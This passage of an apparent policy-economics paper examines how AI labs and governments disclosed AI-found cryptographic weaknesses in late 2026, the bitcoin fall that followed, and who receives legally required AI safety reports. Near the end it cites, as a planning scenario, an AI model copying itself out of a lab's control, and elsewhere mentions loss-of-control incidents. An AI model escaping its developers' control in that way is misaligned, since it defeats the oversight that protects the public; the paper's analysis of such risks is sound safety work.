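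VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that officials and the labs began talking privately in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that their models were progressing unexpectedly fast on the relevant mathematics. VandeHei also reports that the administration asked the labs to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. According to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, the NSA disputes reports that it asked for a pause.

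The first public warning came on 2 December, when the NSA and two other government agencies said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but on the same day the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods. That night, eight technology companies, including Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, urged organisations to upgrade. They did so after private briefings, according to an Axios report cited in Political Wire's *Eight Tech Giants Make Urgent AI Encryption Warning* (2026).

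Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid but declined to name the algorithms. The centre kept its timetable, under which the most important systems should switch by the end of 2030. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own switch forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

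The order of these disclosures resembles Ding's confidential channel followed by a public warning. Unlike in Ding's model, a government passed the warning on without naming the companies behind it, so defenders could start work on 2 December without knowing which lab had made the discovery. The companies stayed unnamed for only three days, and many people would have guessed Anthropic or OpenAI anyway. Still, a regulator with reports from many labs could warn defenders in the same way while telling rivals less about who was ahead.

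Leaving out the source also caused confusion. On 30 November, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the post-quantum standards. It had first shown the work to outside cryptographers and the US government. Matishak and Martin wrote on 2 December that it wasn't clear whether the agencies meant this research. A company that thought they did might have distrusted the new standards and delayed its upgrade, when the agencies wanted it to hurry. Whitehouse said the next day that the two findings were unrelated, and the labs repeated this in their joint statement.

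A warning about cryptography can do good by coordinating people. A secure connection uses post-quantum encryption only if the software at both ends supports it, so each organisation gains more from upgrading when others have upgraded. Here the extra weight people give to a public signal is useful, as in Angeletos and Pavan's investment model. A private briefing could have prepared the eight large companies, but thousands of smaller ones also needed to know that everyone else had heard the warning.

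### The fall in bitcoin

BNN Bloomberg's *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026) reports that Bitcoin fell by almost 14% on 3 December before recovering slightly. Early on 5 December it was below $41,000, about half its level a month earlier, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026). The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that after the joint statement later that day, the price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 but had lost the gain by mid-afternoon.

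Bitcoin owners authorise payments with signatures based on elliptic curves, a branch of mathematics that many other security systems also use. The government and the labs did not say whether the discoveries affected elliptic-curve cryptography. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, who had received a private briefing, gave the public more information. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes his advice on which systems to upgrade: "Assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography." RSA is another widely used method.

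Owners may have sold because they feared that thieves would one day forge their signatures, or because they expected other people to sell. As with the bank lists of 1932, the fall in price doesn't distinguish between these motives. The price may also have fallen for other reasons. The National's *Bitcoin hits 34-month low after AI encryption call* (2026) reports that it was already sliding after a $6.3 billion breach of the exchange Binance, and BNN Bloomberg says that investors were expecting higher interest rates.

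If the warning did contribute to the fall, more detail could have reduced the fall by showing owners that elliptic curves were safe, or deepened it by showing that they weren't. Naming the algorithms would also have told attackers which mathematics to study. Upgrading Bitcoin requires wide agreement among its users, and Inquisitr reports that the bank Standard Chartered halved its 2027 price forecast because it thought upgrading could be slow. A precise warning is more dangerous for a system that can't respond quickly, since attackers may be ready before its users are.

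The labs gave attackers some help by confirming that AI models can find such weaknesses, because others then know that the search is worth the effort. The labs responded to this concern by citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is a good argument for looking for weaknesses and warning defenders, but it doesn't settle how much to publish. An adversary who will find a weakness anyway may find it sooner with a hint, which would leave defenders less time to respond.

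### Who receives the reports that laws require

Anthropic and OpenAI chose what to disclose in both cases, but several laws and agreements now require some reporting. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the relevant duties in August 2026. In the White House accord of September 2026, six companies made voluntary commitments to the US government.

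Ding's example shows why it matters who receives a compulsory report. If every lab had to publish every dangerous finding, the rival would know that 70% of labs with such findings were advanced and would always pursue, so overall risk would be 0.2 points higher than with no reports. If the labs had to send the same evidence to the same defenders in confidence, the risk would fall by 0.6 points. Compulsory publication would work as well as confidential reporting if dangerous findings were a weaker sign of progress. For instance, if only 55% of labs with such findings were advanced, the rival would stay on schedule.

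The table sorts the main duties by who receives the information.

| Audience | Duty | Where it appears | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Publish a safety framework | California, New York | What the company has promised to do |
| Public | Publish a report when releasing a model | California, New York; summaries where necessary under the EU code | Risks of a model that it can often test itself |
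| Regulator | Summarise risks from models in internal use | California | Nothing, unless the summary leaks |
| Regulator | Report serious incidents | California, New York, EU code | Little, unless the report leaks |
| Regulator | Submit a full safety report on each model | EU code | Nothing, unless the report leaks |
| Auditor or outside evaluator | Allow outside checks | White House accord; EU code in many cases | Depends on what the company or auditor publishes |

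A safety framework describes how a company will test its models and what it will do if they turn out to be dangerous. Publishing one reveals little about current progress, so the danger in Ding's model hardly arises. However, *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) notes that Anthropic's policy has allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold without them. If several companies had such clauses, one company's retreat could lead the others to follow. That risk comes from the clauses rather than from their publication, which at least lets critics see them.

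Reports on released models also seem fairly safe, because a rival can usually buy access to a new model on its release day and run its own tests. An exception is a report that reveals a danger ordinary users can't observe, perhaps because the company has blocked the relevant answers. California lets companies remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, if they describe what kind of information they removed and why.

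Morris and Shin's reason for withholding information probably does not apply to the general public, because most people, unlike rival labs, have no private information about how dangerous a new model is. If one respected lab reported that a certain kind of training was safe, other labs might cancel their own tests, like the bus firm that stopped its market research. If the report included the methods and failed tests as well as the conclusion, other labs could more easily judge whether the result applied to them.

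Rivals know least about the models a company uses internally before release, so news of these models is most likely to trigger pursuit. California requires the largest developers to send summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use to its Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and exempts these summaries from its public records law. In Ding's terms, this is a compulsory report through a confidential channel.

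The example's 0.6-point fall assumes that defenders receive the evidence and act on it, so there is no fall if a regulator merely files the report. An emergency office can pass a warning to hospitals or power companies, but it doesn't maintain the world's software, and sharing details widely enough to be useful raises the risk of a leak. For cryptography, the labs chose agencies that could judge the mathematics and had classified channels to their allies.

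Incident reports have shorter deadlines. New York allows 72 hours. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU code allows between two and 15 days, depending on the harm. These duties cover events such as serious harm, theft of a model or loss of control over one. They probably wouldn't have covered the cryptographic weaknesses, since a lab that finds a weakness in a test hasn't had an accident. Yet Ding's model applies most directly to findings of this type, and defenders may benefit most from a few months' notice of them.

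California's Office of Emergency Services will also publish a yearly summary of incidents, without naming companies, starting in 2027. Because there are so few large developers, readers may guess which one had a problem. But rivals gain little from learning about a developer's progress many months late.

Reuters reported in early December 2026 that, under the White House accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX will set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. An auditor can examine unreleased models and publish only whether a company meets its commitments, so rivals would learn little. But the companies will choose and pay their auditors, and will have to do so before they know the standards. If all six hire the same firm, or firms that use the same tests, they could also all miss the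 same problems, as Barr fears banks will if they rely on the Federal Reserve's models.

Compulsory reporting may also change which tests companies run, because a lab that must report every dangerous finding has a reason to test less thoroughly. Ding mentions this possibility but does not model it. Confidential reports reduce this incentive because a bad result does less damage to the lab's position, but a regulator would still need to specify some tests that every developer must run.

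### What secrecy would cost

In economic models where publication does harm, whoever receives a confidential report is usually assumed to be competent and honest. In practice, people need some way to check. VandeHei reports that the Trump administration has privately rejected or pulled back several AI models, and compares the process to "a secret regulatory regime". He thinks the handling of the encryption problem was sensible. He may be right, but outsiders can't tell whether the government stopped the right models or treated one company more gently than another. They also can't settle whether the NSA asked for a pause, because the people who know disagree in public and the records are secret.

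Secrecy can protect a company as well as the public. A lab might ask a regulator to keep a report confidential because the report would embarrass the lab, and officials might agree because it would also show that they had acted too slowly. One remedy is to wait until most important systems have switched to the new standards, then publish what the labs found in cryptography and when they told the government. Attackers would gain little from the information by then, and voters could judge how the labs and officials had behaved. The labs haven't promised to do this.

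Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks that researchers had found with Mythos Preview on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Anthropic could publish the details because the attacks affected no system in use. A cryptographer's blog post, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), explains that the HAWK attack is easy to verify, because anyone can run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the secret keys. The improved attack on AES is harder to verify, because even if a computer checks a formal proof of it, a human expert still has to confirm that the proof is about the right statement.

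Nobody outside a small group can make such checks on the December discoveries. The British confirmation that they are valid is valuable evidence because it comes from experts in another country, but those experts learned of the discovery from the NSA. Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts had seen no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly to the new algorithms. For a finding this sensitive, confidential review by several independent groups may be the best available substitute for publication.

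In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's publicly available models to find problems that their own tests might have missed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). Since those models were already on the market, each company learned little about how far ahead the other was. Testing unreleased models would catch problems earlier, but it would also show rivals the progress that Ding's advanced labs try to hide.

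AI labs also need to know what others will do in a crisis. Mengesha argues that labs have put most of their effort into preventing disasters and very little into coordinating their responses if prevention fails. A lab may have a policy of pausing after a certain warning sign, but it doesn't know whether its rivals, its cloud provider or the government would act on the same sign. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which people stopped contributing enough to avert a disaster when they were unsure how much was needed, and attributes this partly to each person becoming less confident that the others would contribute.

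Mengesha's remedy is a public registry of scenarios, such as an AI model that copies itself out of a lab's control. Labs, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans that state what would make them act, what they would do and how much they would spend. Everybody could read the scenarios, but access to the plans could be limited to the organisations involved and the authority that runs the registry. This would give participants common knowledge of each other's plans without revealing their responses to attackers. Rivals would also learn little about a lab's current progress, because its plan for responding to a dangerous model can be the same whether the danger is a month or five years away.

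Sharing plans doesn't guarantee cooperation, because a lab might abandon its plan to pause if it learned that no rival would. The registry could still help by revealing this before a crisis, while governments have time to change the incentives. Companies may prefer to stay vague because, as Mengesha notes, ambiguity preserves their bargaining power with regulators and competitors.

A company could also file an impressive plan that it has no intention of following. Mengesha suggests that companies post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act when the conditions they had set were met. Someone would have to decide whether the conditions had been met, and for an unreleased model only the company, its auditor or a regulator would have the evidence. Rivals would need to trust whoever saw that evidence, though they wouldn't need to see it themselves.
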